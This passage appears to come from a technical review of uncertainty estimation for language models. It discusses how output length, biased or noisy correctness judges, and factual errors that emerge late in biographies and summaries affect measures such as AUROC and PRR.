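Uncertainty based on sequence probability rises with length, as expected. Perplexity and mean token entropy, which are normalized for length, fall as the text grows. Their slopes were negative in all 24 combinations of model and translation set, and 46 of the 48 slopes were statistically significant. The two exceptions were perplexity on Finnish with Llama and with Gemma. On news summaries, the normalized scores depend on length more strongly than the unnormalized score does.

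One likely reason is that a text has some uncertainty that doesn't grow with its length, such as the choice of how to begin. If the first token has a probability of 0.2 and every later one has 0.95, the average negative log-probability is 0.44 for 4 tokens and 0.09 for 40. Dividing by length overcorrects here, making the shorter text look much less certain even though the first token and each later token have the same probabilities in both texts.

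### Subtracting the trend

Vashurin and colleagues propose removing the trend instead of dividing by length. They fit the line on a training set,

û = α × length + β

and then subtract its prediction from the score of each new output:

corrected uncertainty = u − û

A positive result means the output is more uncertain than usual for its length. Suppose half of the texts in the opening example contain the error, at both lengths. With the sign of the sums reversed, the average uncertainty is 2.15 at 10 tokens and 16.90 at 150, so the line is û = 0.105 × length + 1.10. Subtracting the line's value from each text's uncertainty leaves −1.10 for both correct texts and +1.10 for both wrong ones, so the error has the same effect on the corrected score at both lengths.

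In real cases, scores also vary randomly. The line removes the average effect of length, but the scores of long texts still have a larger spread, 6.1 against 1.6 for short texts in the example above. After the correction, long texts would therefore be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, whether or not they contain an error.

Subtracting the whole trend also assumes that quality doesn't depend on length. Vashurin and colleagues make that assumption for translation, where the source sentence largely determines the length of the output. They report that most of the slopes of translation quality against length are not significant, but 45 of the 72 slopes in their figures are significant at the 5% level. These slopes are small, between −0.18 and 0.17, compared with 0.20 to 0.63 for sequence probability, so the correction probably removes little real information.

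For the other two tasks the assumption is clearly wrong. Longer maths solutions were less often correct, with slopes of −0.28 for Llama and −0.19 for Gemma, and longer summaries got slightly better grades, with slopes of 0.06 and 0.13. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line, q̂ = δ × length + γ, to the quality grades and put that trend back in:

corrected uncertainty = u − û − q̂

In maths δ is negative, so subtracting q̂ makes longer solutions more uncertain again, by as much as their accuracy falls. This version needs quality labels for the training outputs, but not for new ones. Uncertainty and accuracy must also be on similar scales, because if uncertainty is in the tens and accuracy is between 0 and 1, the second line has little effect.

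The table gives the average change in PRR across models and datasets. MetricX, like COMET, is a model that grades translations.

| Average gain in PRR | Translation (COMET) | Translation (MetricX) | Summaries (AlignScore) | Maths (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
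| Entropy without grouping | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Entropy without grouping, normalized | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The correction helps translation most. When Llama translated from Finnish, it raised the PRR of sequence probability from 0.19 to 0.47 under COMET. Corrected mean token entropy was the best score for Llama on all eight translation sets, and the correction raised its PRR on Czech from 0.44 to 0.58. A few results got worse, including sequence probability on the newer Russian set, which fell from 0.43 to 0.41.

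The gains on news summaries were small. For Llama, the best score had a PRR of 0.37 with or without correction. For Gemma, correction raised the best PRR from 0.35 to 0.38. In maths, correction improved perplexity and mean token entropy a good deal, but other scores were already better without it, so the best PRR rose only from 0.36 to 0.40 for Llama and from 0.39 to 0.40 for Gemma.

The slopes explain much of this pattern. In maths, perplexity falls with length while errors become more common, so removing its length trend helps. Uncertainty from sequence probability rises with length, as errors do, and the correction doesn't improve it. On summaries, uncertainty from sequence probability trends in the wrong direction because longer summaries got better grades, and the correction improves it more than it improves perplexity.

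Replacing the straight line with a quadratic made Llama's mean token entropy do worse on all eight translation sets under COMET (0.46 instead of 0.58 on Czech), yet a cubic did about as well as the line. A straight line is a quadratic with no bend, so a well-fitted quadratic shouldn't do that much worse. The method may be more sensitive to how the curve is fitted than the average gains suggest.

The summary results also disagree with those from LM-Polygraph. There, perplexity had a PRR of −0.15 on XSum summaries by Mistral 7B, and scores that compare samples did best. Here, perplexity reaches 0.37 and 0.35 before any correction, while lexical similarity gets only 0.09 and 0.04. The models differ, and the grading may too. Vashurin and colleagues describe AlignScore as comparing the summary with the article, whereas LM-Polygraph used it to compare outputs with reference texts. Whatever the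 cause, token probabilities don't always fail on news summaries.

The correction was tested on single-sentence summaries, translations that are mostly single sentences, and maths solutions that end in one right or wrong number, but not on biographies. It might also help on texts of several hundred tokens, but that is an inference. It would need to be refitted for them, and it isn't obvious in advance whether quality would rise or fall with length. Longer biographies could be more accurate if a model writes more about people it knows well, or less accurate because claims tend to get worse later in a text.

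### Maths problems, where length predicts errors

Malinin and Gales found in 2020 that dividing by length helped in translation and speech recognition, and it also helps on average in the newer translation results. For Llama, the mean PRR over the eight sets rises from 0.37 with sequence probability to 0.41 with perplexity, which is normalized for length, under COMET, and from 0.20 to 0.40 under MetricX. But sequence probability did better on both Russian sets under COMET, and slightly better on the maths problems.

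The case against normalization is much stronger on harder maths problems. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) had small open models solve problems step by step and scored the solutions. Its method adds small random changes to the model's attention weights, averages the resulting predictions, measures the entropy at each token and sums it over the solution. The paper also compares summing and averaging over tokens for several scores. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH500, and 5,000 difficult problems from DeepScaleR. The model solved 44%, 26% and 14% of the problems in these sets, respectively.

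| AUROC | GSM8K, averaged | GSM8K, summed | MATH500, averaged | MATH500, summed | DeepScaleR, averaged | DeepScaleR, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| TokUR, total uncertainty | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| DeepConf | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

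Averaging over tokens lowers the performance of plain log-probability from 0.79 to 0.55 on MATH500 and from 0.83 to 0.54 on DeepScaleR, leaving it barely better than chance on both. But averaging improves Self-Certainty and DeepConf, which perform far below chance without it.

Length alone accounts for both results. Ranking the solutions by length, with shorter ones first, has an AUROC of 0.66 on GSM8K, 0.76 on MATH500 and 0.79 on DeepScaleR. Summed log-probability benefits from this pattern because log-probabilities are negative, so their sum falls as a solution gets longer. Self-Certainty and DeepConf measure confidence, and summing them makes longer solutions look more confident. Summed Self-Certainty measures little besides length. When its ranking is reversed, its AUROCs are 0.66, 0.76 and 0.79, the same as those for length to two decimals.

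This distorts the comparison between methods. In their main results, Zhang and colleagues compare their summed score with averaged log-probability, and their score leads 0.81 to 0.55 on MATH500. When log-probability is also summed, the lead shrinks to 0.81 to 0.79. Nearly all of the advantage came from not dividing by length, and counting tokens captures most of what the sum measures.

Longer solutions fail more often because hard problems need more steps, and each step can go wrong. If each step is right 98% of the time, a 5-step solution is fully right 90% of the time and a 20-step solution 67% of the time. In that case, length separates hard problems from easy ones, much as fame separates people when claims about them are ranked together, but it does little to show which of two attempts at the same problem is correct.

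As a partial check, Zhang and colleagues sorted 5,500 problems into eleven difficulty levels, based on how many times another model failed in ten attempts, and computed the AUROC of their score within each level. The AUROC tended to fall as the problems got harder but stayed above chance at every level, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

Whether length helps predict errors in a biography depends partly on how correctness is graded. Suppose 95% of claims are true regardless of how long the text is. A biography of 10 claims is then free of errors 60% of the time, and one of 40 claims 13% of the time. If one false claim makes the whole text wrong, longer biographies are wrong more often simply because they contain more claims, so some of the accuracy a summed score gains by tracking length is legitimate. If the grade is factual precision, the share of claims that are true, both biographies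 have an expected grade of 95% and length does not help predict it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested biographies from FActScore, written by Qwen 2.5 3B, with GPT-5 mini splitting and judging the claims. Overall factual precision was 52%. It was 45% in the half of the answers with the highest average log-probability, 40% in the half chosen by Self-Certainty and 42% in the half chosen by DeepConf, so all three did worse than random selection would have. The half chosen by TokUR's total uncertainty had a precision of 60%. If these are the same versions as in the main maths results, the three weaker scores are averages and TokUR is a sum. The averages would select worse text if they indicated higher confidence for longer text and the longer biographies were less accurate. Ranking the same biographies by length alone would show how much of TokUR's gain comes from preferring short ones.

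Some researchers still recommend length normalization for long outputs. In *UMPIRE*, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about images, audio and video. Their score combines the spread of several sampled answers in the model's embedding space with the average of 1 − p, where p is an answer's sequence probability. They advise using p unchanged for short answers and normalizing it by length for long ones.

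Lau and colleagues have little choice but to normalize for length, because their formula uses 1 − p, where p is the probability of the whole sequence. At 0.95 per token, an answer of 1,740 tokens (the average in their long tests) has a p of about 10⁻³⁹, so 1 − p is effectively 1 for every answer. The logarithm of p would still distinguish between answers. On five sets of short visual questions, normalization changed the AUROC by 0.01 at most. On long visual reasoning, the normalized score had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.75 and beat the best competing method by about 0.02, but Lau and colleagues don't report the unnormalized score there. Their results are compatible with dividing by length, but they didn't compare it with the sum, which did best on long maths solutions.

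### When the judge also prefers short answers

An uncertainty score that depends on length can still get a high AUROC if the correctness labels depend on length too. Many studies have labelled short answers by word overlap with a reference. ROUGE-L, one measure of this overlap, usually combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that the answer contains, so each unmatched word in the answer lowers the grade.

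In this example, the question is who wrote *1984*, the reference answer is "George Orwell", and any answer scoring above 0.3 counts as correct. The confidence values are invented sequence probabilities.

| Answer | Words | Really correct? | ROUGE-L | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "George Orwell" | 2 | yes | 1.00 | correct | 0.50 |
| "George Eliot" | 2 | no | 0.50 | correct | 0.30 |
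| "The novel 1984 was written by the English author and journalist George Orwell" | 13 | yes | 0.27 | incorrect | 0.05 |
| The same sentence with "Aldous Huxley" | 13 | no | 0.00 | incorrect | 0.02 |

The AUROC of the confidence values is 0.75 with the true labels, because the correct long answer ranks below "George Eliot". It rises to 1 with the ROUGE-L labels, because the confidence values and ROUGE-L both penalize long answers. Ranking by length alone also has an AUROC of 1 with the ROUGE-L labels, but 0.5 with the true ones.

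Santilli and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran eight uncertainty methods on four models (Falcon 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and two versions of Mistral 7B) and four question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA), prompting the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence. They then changed only the judge, using seven: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L, SQuAD's word-overlap measure, two embedding-based measures (BERTScore and SentenceBERT), AlignScore, and Qwen2.5 72B, prompted to judge whether the answer matches the reference.

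Four people also labeled each of 450 answers. The agreement column below gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The four people's kappa with each other was 0.83 to 0.86. The other columns give rank correlations between the judge's verdict and the answer's length or the model's confidence.

| Judge (threshold) | Agreement with people | Length | Sequence probability | Perplexity |
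|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (0.1) | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| ROUGE-L (0.5) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| BERTScore (0.8) | 0.13–0.16 | −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| ROUGE-L, recall only (1.0) | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| AlignScore (0.5) | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Sequence probability has a correlation of −0.9 with answer length. Under ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1, it appears to predict correctness very well, while perplexity appears useless. When Qwen is the judge, perplexity does slightly better than sequence probability. In the AUROC results, the ranking of methods also changes with the judge. Counting tokens or characters is competitive with uncertainty methods when the judge uses word overlap or embeddings, but ranks last when the judge is AlignScore or Qwen.

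A method trained on these labels can also pick up their length bias. Santilli and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict correctness from the model's internal state. The confidence of a probe trained on ROUGE-L labels had a correlation of −0.7 with length, compared with 0 for a probe trained on Qwen's labels.

All this concerns one-sentence answers. Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model as the judge, after checking it against human labels for each new task. They also warn that using the same model as the judge and in the uncertainty method could create a new shared bias.

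Biased judging can't explain every drop in accuracy between short and long output. The LM-Polygraph comparison used AlignScore to grade both the trivia answers and the summaries, and Santilli and colleagues found in their tests that AlignScore's scores hardly depended on length. But studies that grade short answers by ROUGE-L probably overstate how well sequence probability works on those answers, which would make any drop on longer output look larger.

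The length correction for summaries is open to the same objection. Vashurin and colleagues fit the quality trend with AlignScore and then grade the corrected score with AlignScore. If AlignScore gives longer summaries higher scores regardless of their accuracy, the correction carries that bias into the uncertainty score. Even a slight shared bias could account for the average gains of 0.01 to 0.03. The gains in maths don't have this problem, because answers there are graded on whether the number is right.

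### Noisy labels on biographies

Labels can also be wrong without favouring any method. Santilli and colleagues work out what random label errors do to AUROC, and their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of "correct" labels that are right and b is the share of "incorrect" labels that are right. They call the result unbiased in the main text, but by their own derivation it moves toward 0.5 as the labels get worse. What random errors leave intact, on average, is the order of the methods.

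This matters for biographies because automated fact-checking makes many mistakes. In one 2025 check, FActScore's labels matched human judgment on only 70% of claims. If a and b are both 0.7, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.62. With short-answer labels that are right 95% of the time, it would be measured as 0.77. A study that compared the two would report a drop of 0.15 even though the true AUROC was the same for both.

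Under the same assumptions, even a perfect score could not exceed 0.70. A higher figure on such labels would mean that more than 70% of them were correct, that the errors were unevenly split between the two kinds of label, or that the errors weren't random.

Labeling errors that correlate with the uncertainty score have the opposite effect. When FActScore marks true claims about obscure people as unsupported, it inflates the AUROC of any score that is less confident about those people, which hides part of a real drop in AUROC. Which effect is larger depends on the score, so the 70% figure can't be used as a general correction for published results.

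Wrong labels are most likely to distort claim-level scores, where each one counts separately. They distort grades for whole biographies less, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

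## Errors that come late in biographies and summaries

The later a claim comes in a biography, the less likely it is to be true. Min and colleagues found this in 2023 for all three chatbots they tested, including the one that could search the web, and suggested two causes. Biographies open with facts such as nationality and profession, which training data repeats most often. A model also continues from the text it has already written, so one mistake may lead to another.

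*Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) found the same decline in GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Mistral. Later sentences were less factual and contained more unsupported claims.

The two causes would affect uncertainty scores differently. If late claims are false because the model learned little about the facts, its samples should differ on those claims, and a score that compares samples can detect the errors. If the claims follow from an earlier mistake, the model may give them high probability, and a score based on token probabilities will then miss the errors.

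### Biographies that start true and turn false

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, measured how cleanly a biography divides into a true beginning and a false remainder. They had Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, write 500 biographies of about 44 claims each, and labelled the claims with a version of FActScore's automated procedure. Only 45% of the claims were true. Their drift score tries every place where the text could be split in two:

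drift score = the highest value, over all splits, of ½ × (share of true claims before the split + share of false claims after it)

Suppose ten claims are, in order, three true, one false, one true and five false. If the list is split after the third claim, 3/3 of the claims before the split are true and 6/7 of those after it are false. The average of these fractions is the score, 0.93, and no other split gives a higher one. A score of 1 means that every true claim comes before every false one.

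Llama 2 70B averaged a drift score of 0.78, or 0.80 without the biographies that were entirely true or entirely false. GPT-4 also averaged 0.78, and the two smaller Llama 2 models averaged 0.76 and 0.77. Larger models wrote more true claims, but the pattern of true claims followed by false ones was about as strong.

These averages overstate the drift. Spataru and colleagues expected a score of around 0.5 for a text with no clear separation between true and false claims, but the formula uses the split that gives the highest score, so such a text can score well above that. Twelve claims that alternate between true and false get 0.77 if the split may come after the first claim. The researchers require a minimum number of claims on each side, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

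The significance test is better evidence because it compares each biography's score with the scores of the same claims in random order. A little over 40% of the Llama 2 70B biographies had a significantly high drift score on this test. In the others, the order of true and false claims could have been due to chance.

The errors also didn't come especially late. In 37% of the biographies, the best split between true and false claims fell within the first tenth of the claims, and fewer than 7% had ten true claims before the first false one. The drift scores for very famous people clustered around one value, but those for obscure people fell into two groups. Spataru and colleagues suggest that the model either gave a few true facts about an obscure person and then drifted into false ones, or mixed true and false claims from the start.

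Cutting each biography off at its best split left ten claims on average, 82% of which were true. This removed 92% of the false claims, but also 58% of the true ones. These figures imply that about a third of the claims after the split were true. No real system could make these cuts, because finding the best split requires the true/false labels. Using the labels to choose the split also exaggerates the difference in accuracy between the two parts.

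### GPT-4o at 100 to 500 words

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, studied the same question with a much more accurate model. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in FActScore and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from around 100 to 500 words.

They also built a new fact-checker, which looks for each claim on a Wikipedia page and runs a Google search if the page doesn't support it. It agreed with human annotators on 89% of 786 claims, compared with 70% for FActScore's procedure. Minor details tend to come late in a biography, and a single Wikipedia page is more likely to omit them, so a checker limited to that page may exaggerate the decline.

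Factual precision still fell with length. For biographies, it was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500, so the error rate rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. For the other subjects, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. If a 500-word biography has five times as many claims as a 100-word one, it has nearly nine times as many false ones.

These figures also show roughly where the decline happens. Assume that claims are equally dense at every length and that a longer biography starts with the same material as a shorter one. The precision of the second hundred words is then

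(200 × 92.2% − 100 × 94.5%) ÷ 100 = 89.9%

and the same calculation for words 201 to 500 gives 89.4%. So precision drops after the first hundred words and then hardly changes.

Accuracy by sentence follows the same pattern. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues used for a later test, 97.1% of claims in the first sentence were true, compared with 92.0% in the second and 90.8% across all sentences after the first. Most of GPT-4o's decline therefore comes right after the first sentence. The 500-word average continues to fall mainly because the more accurate first sentence makes up less of the text.

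Zhao and colleagues then tested three explanations on biographies: earlier errors cause later ones, the growing text makes the task harder, or the model runs out of facts it knows well.

### Whether one error leads to the next

They first checked whether false claims come in streaks. For each biography, they wrote 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one, and computed the autocorrelation of the series, which is the correlation between claims k places apart:

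r(k) = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) ÷ Σ (x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the value for claim t, and x̄ is the biography's error rate. The autocorrelation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. Zhao and colleagues call this a weak, short-term effect.

At an error rate of 9.5%, an autocorrelation of 0.1 implies that a claim is false about 19% of the time after a false claim and 9% after a true one. A false claim would therefore roughly double the risk that the next claim is false. But some of this effect may come from how the checker splits sentences. If a model invents an appearance in a television series, the checker can count the invention as two neighbouring false claims.

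The formula also subtracts each biography's own error rate, so it can't show whether a mistake at the start makes the whole text worse. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which GPT-4o continued each biography from both its original first sentence and a falsified version. In their example, Harrison Ford's date of birth changes from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| Factual precision | First sentence | Second sentence | All after the first |
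|---|---|---|---|
| Original first sentence | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Falsified first sentence | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The false opening had almost no effect on what followed. The continuations were slightly shorter, at 58.6 claims compared with 60.4, which may explain their marginally higher precision.

However, the test introduced little error. The first sentence lost only 14 points of precision, so most of its claims stayed true, and few later claims in a biography depend on the exact date of birth. A false profession would be a harder test, because the model would have to invent a matching career.

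A wrong fact can cause later errors when the text that follows elaborates on it. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers to obscure factual questions. In each answer, a model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. The answers came from GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B, with 72 from ALLaM, the smallest. When the researchers replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and had the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

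Replacing a wrong fact with a different wrong fact prevented later errors about as well as correcting it. Among the 97 answers in which the model continued after both replacements, 54.6% had no later errors after the correct fact and 60.8% had none after the new wrong one, a difference well within chance. When asked for the fact directly, the models gave the right answer only twice in 111 attempts, so they weren't suppressing knowledge to stay consistent with an earlier mistake.

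Part of the improvement may come from how Sadi and colleagues chose the answers. They selected answers in which later claims built on a wrong fact, so almost any new continuation would probably contain fewer errors. They acknowledge that some of the later claims may have been separate inventions that a new start happens to produce less often.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the 2026 study, the answers continued for about 29 words after the wrong fact and often elaborated on it, whereas a biography soon moves on to claims that don't depend on its opening. Error propagation is therefore a weak explanation for a general decline over 500 words, but a plausible one for clusters of false claims about the same invented event.

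### Running out of well-known facts

To test whether longer preceding text makes later text less accurate, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for two sections about the same person. The first covered early life or personal life and ranged from 100 to 500 words. The second always covered the person's career in 200 words, and the fact-checker graded only this section.

The length of the first section made no real difference to the precision of the career section. When the first section covered early life, precision was 92.5% after about 100 words and 92.3% after about 400. When it covered personal life, precision was 92.5% after about 150 words and 92.8% after about 450. This is further evidence against error propagation, since a longer first section presumably contained more errors. But 500 words is a short context for GPT-4o, so the result may not hold for texts of many thousands of words.

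The remaining explanation is that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to fill the rest of the text with less reliable ones. To test this, the researchers kept each response at about 400 words and varied the number of topics it covered. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote two separate responses, one on early life and one on career. In the other, each response covered both topics in about 200 words apiece, and the researchers asked for the topics in both orders. Both conditions therefore had the same total number of words on each topic, but the single-topic responses had to go into more depth.

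Factual precision rose from 86.0% with one topic per response to 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. The gain was between 2.3 and 2.9 points for every pair of topics. Zhao and colleagues conclude that running out of facts is the primary cause of the decline in precision in longer responses.

Another comparison in their results supports this. When GPT-4o could choose what to include, its 500-word biographies had a precision of 90.5%, higher than that of the 400-word responses on prescribed topics in the two pairs above. Given the choice, the model seems to include facts it is more likely to get right. If so, length lowers precision mainly because a longer response leaves the model less choice about which facts to include.

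Topic may matter more than length or position. Career sections had a precision of about 92.5% in the context test. If they had the same precision in the two-topic responses, and both topics contained the same number of claims, the early-life sections had a precision of only 84%. Ordinary biographies tend to cover topics in a similar order, so part of any difference between positions may be due to topic.

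One of the paper's examples also fits the explanation poorly. GPT-4o's 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru dated his appointment as Chief Justice in Andhra Pradesh to February 2010. The 200-word version dated it to 2009, which the researchers give as an example of unsupported detail in longer text. If the 2010 date is right, the model could produce the correct date but still wrote a wrong one in the longer version.

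*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares facts requested one at a time with the same facts requested together in a longer answer. Almost all the models were more accurate when answering separately. In the longer answers, accuracy was lower for facts that the prompt requested later. Running out of facts doesn't easily explain these results, because the prompt determined both the facts and their order, so the models couldn't leave the obscure ones until last.

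The same paper reports momentum, meaning that correct answers tended to follow correct ones and errors tended to follow errors. Such streaks also occur when a model knows some subjects better than others, so they don't prove that one answer influences the next. But together with the effect of order, they suggest that findings from GPT-4o's biographies shouldn't be generalized to every model and task. Most of the models in this comparison were only 30% to 50% accurate, while GPT-4o's biographies were more than 90% accurate, and earlier errors may matter more when there are more of them.

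### Long summaries of long documents

Late errors also occur in summaries, even though the source document supplies the facts. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarize documents of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries were up to 30% of the document's length, and the longest were 1,600 to 2,000 words.

They measured faithfulness, meaning how well the document supports the summary. A language model split each summary sentence into claims, and an entailment model compared every claim with every sentence of the document and kept the highest score. Yang and colleagues then divided each summary into five equal parts and computed

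late drop = average faithfulness of the first four parts − faithfulness of the last part

They call this "sensitivity" and report it in percentage points. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on Wikipedia articles.

| Model and article length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Late drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.3 |
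| Llama, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 10.8 |
| Mistral, 1,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.0 |
| Mistral, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 5.5 |

Over all eight article lengths, the late drop averaged 8.4 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral. The first fifth of Mistral's summaries was often the least faithful, so the decline isn't inevitable when a language model writes a long summary. Llama's late drop was never negative on the four kinds of document, which also included scientific papers and government reports. On medical papers, Llama's faithfulness fell below 0.5 by the end of 45-sentence summaries.

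Short summaries of 100 to 200 words also became less faithful toward the end for every model except Mistral. The decline was similar for articles of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, so the amount of text to read doesn't seem to be the main problem.

Yang and colleagues scored human summaries of news articles in the same way, to check whether summaries naturally become less faithful toward the end because writers put the main points first. The human summaries' scores dipped in the middle and recovered, while Llama's fell below 0.6 in the final part.

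The control doesn't fully rule out a flaw in the measure. Because the entailment model processes one document sentence at a time, it may give a low score to a true claim that combines information from several sentences. Model-written summaries often end with a general conclusion of this kind, but the human summaries in this news dataset rarely do, because they are lists of highlights. Checking the final sentences by hand would show how much of the drop comes from false claims.

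### Attention and summarizing in parts

Yang and colleagues suspected that a model attends less to the document as its summary grows. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. In most models other than Mistral, attention shifted toward the generated text as the output grew. Llama also gave the final sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, while Mistral spread its attention evenly over the three positions.

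This is a correlation, and the contrast rests largely on two models that differ in many other ways. Yang and colleagues didn't change the attention weights to see whether the errors would move. Attention could also shift because the model has already made an error, or because closing sentences refer back to the rest of the summary.

They then compared four possible remedies, all on Wikipedia articles of 7,000 tokens.

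| Method | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Late drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without changes | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Summarizing in chunks, then merging | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Sparse attention | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| A Llama model trained on long outputs | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| Decoding that favours the document | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

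Summarizing in chunks worked best and raised the score for the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75. Small differences in the late drop mean little, because Llama with no changes had a late drop of 7.5 in another test with articles of the same length. The measure can also mislead. The model trained on long outputs had a smaller late drop than plain Llama mainly because its score had already fallen to 0.63 in the fourth fifth.

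The decoding method in the bottom row gives more weight to the document when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. It made the first four parts more faithful but left the last at 0.64. If the late errors happened because the model neglected the document in favour of what it learned in training, this method should have helped at the end as well. Working in chunks succeeded, but it isn't clear which of its changes matter, because each partial summary is short, covers a small part of the document and starts without a long summary before it.

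### When the facts are in the source

GPT-4o's biographies and Llama's summaries may therefore become less accurate toward the end for different reasons. A model writing from memory may run out of facts it can recall reliably. A model writing a summary a third as long as the document still has plenty of supported facts, so it doesn't have to invent any. It could, however, run out of points it rates as important or lose track of which passages it has covered.

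The errors also differ in kind. Errors in a biography are false claims, while errors in a summary are unfaithful ones, meaning claims the source document doesn't support. If Llama is summarizing a Wikipedia article and adds a correct fact about its subject from memory, that fact counts as unfaithful. A late drop in faithfulness could therefore come partly from true additions, which a score that measures the model's knowledge would correctly rate as certain.

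Late errors are also common in descriptions of pictures, which, like summaries, have a source. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that invented details appeared earlier in the response when the picture was cropped to about a third of its area. They also appeared earlier when the prompt included two sentences about the picture and asked the model to describe other details. The length of the response alone therefore can't explain when invented details start.

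The paper emphasizes the role of context, but the result could also arise because the model runs out of things to describe. A cropped picture leaves it less to describe, and two sentences written for it already cover some of the obvious details. For summaries, a similar test could give the model the first half of a faithful summary and ask it to write the second. If errors then appeared early in the model's half, the number of words it had written couldn't be the cause.

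### What late errors do to uncertainty scores

A response-level score can't show that a response gets worse at the end. Llama's summaries of 7,000-token articles have an average faithfulness of 0.72 over their five parts, but the last part is ten points less faithful than the rest.

A score based on average token uncertainty might even make a text look more reliable because of its ending. Vashurin and colleagues found that per-token uncertainty falls as outputs get longer. If it also falls within a single text, a long ending lowers the average uncertainty while adding most of the errors. However, their figures compare texts of different lengths and don't show how uncertainty changes within a text.

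Scoring each sentence separately solves the averaging problem but requires a score that works on single sentences. Spataru and colleagues tested several scores on 4,516 sentences from the Llama 2 biographies. The mean and variance of token entropy and the sentence's negative log-probability had little correlation with factual accuracy, and averaging them over five versions of each sentence didn't help. The best score, based on comparing each sentence with the most similar sentence in newly sampled biographies, had a correlation of −0.41 with accuracy.

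They then used this score to stop generation once a sentence's uncertainty was 50% higher than that of the first sentence. This raised factual precision from 45% to 68% and left 13 claims per biography. A simpler rule, which stopped as soon as the end-of-text token was among the model's five most probable next tokens, left 14 claims, of which 58% were true. The gain in precision from the sampling score therefore did not come only from shortening the text, but using the score to stop early still discarded more than half of the true claims.

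Claims that follow from an earlier error are harder to detect. The invented Orwell biography says that he "studied at Oxford", which is false. Suppose the model gave "Oxford" a probability of 0.3 and, continuing from there, gives 0.8 to the statement that he attended Balliol College. Orwell could have attended Balliol only if he studied at Oxford, so the model's probability for the second claim, before it wrote either, was

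0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

A confidence score based only on the tokens of the second claim would be 0.8. That is right for someone who already accepts that Orwell went to Oxford, but far too high for a reader who wants to know whether the claim is true.

Checking the claim against new biographies avoids this problem as long as they don't repeat the mistake. Sadi and colleagues counted later errors but did not record their probabilities, so it is unknown how often models give such claims high probability. None of the 111 original answers corrected itself, so the models were at least more likely to continue the false story than to correct it.

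Confidence thresholds that researchers set on short answers also work less well on late claims, because short answers resemble the opening of a biography more than its end. Suppose that claims with a confidence of at least 0.8 are true 95% of the time in short answers, but only 85% of the time late in biographies. A system that accepts claims at 0.8 or above to keep errors at 5% would then have errors in 15% of the late claims it accepts.

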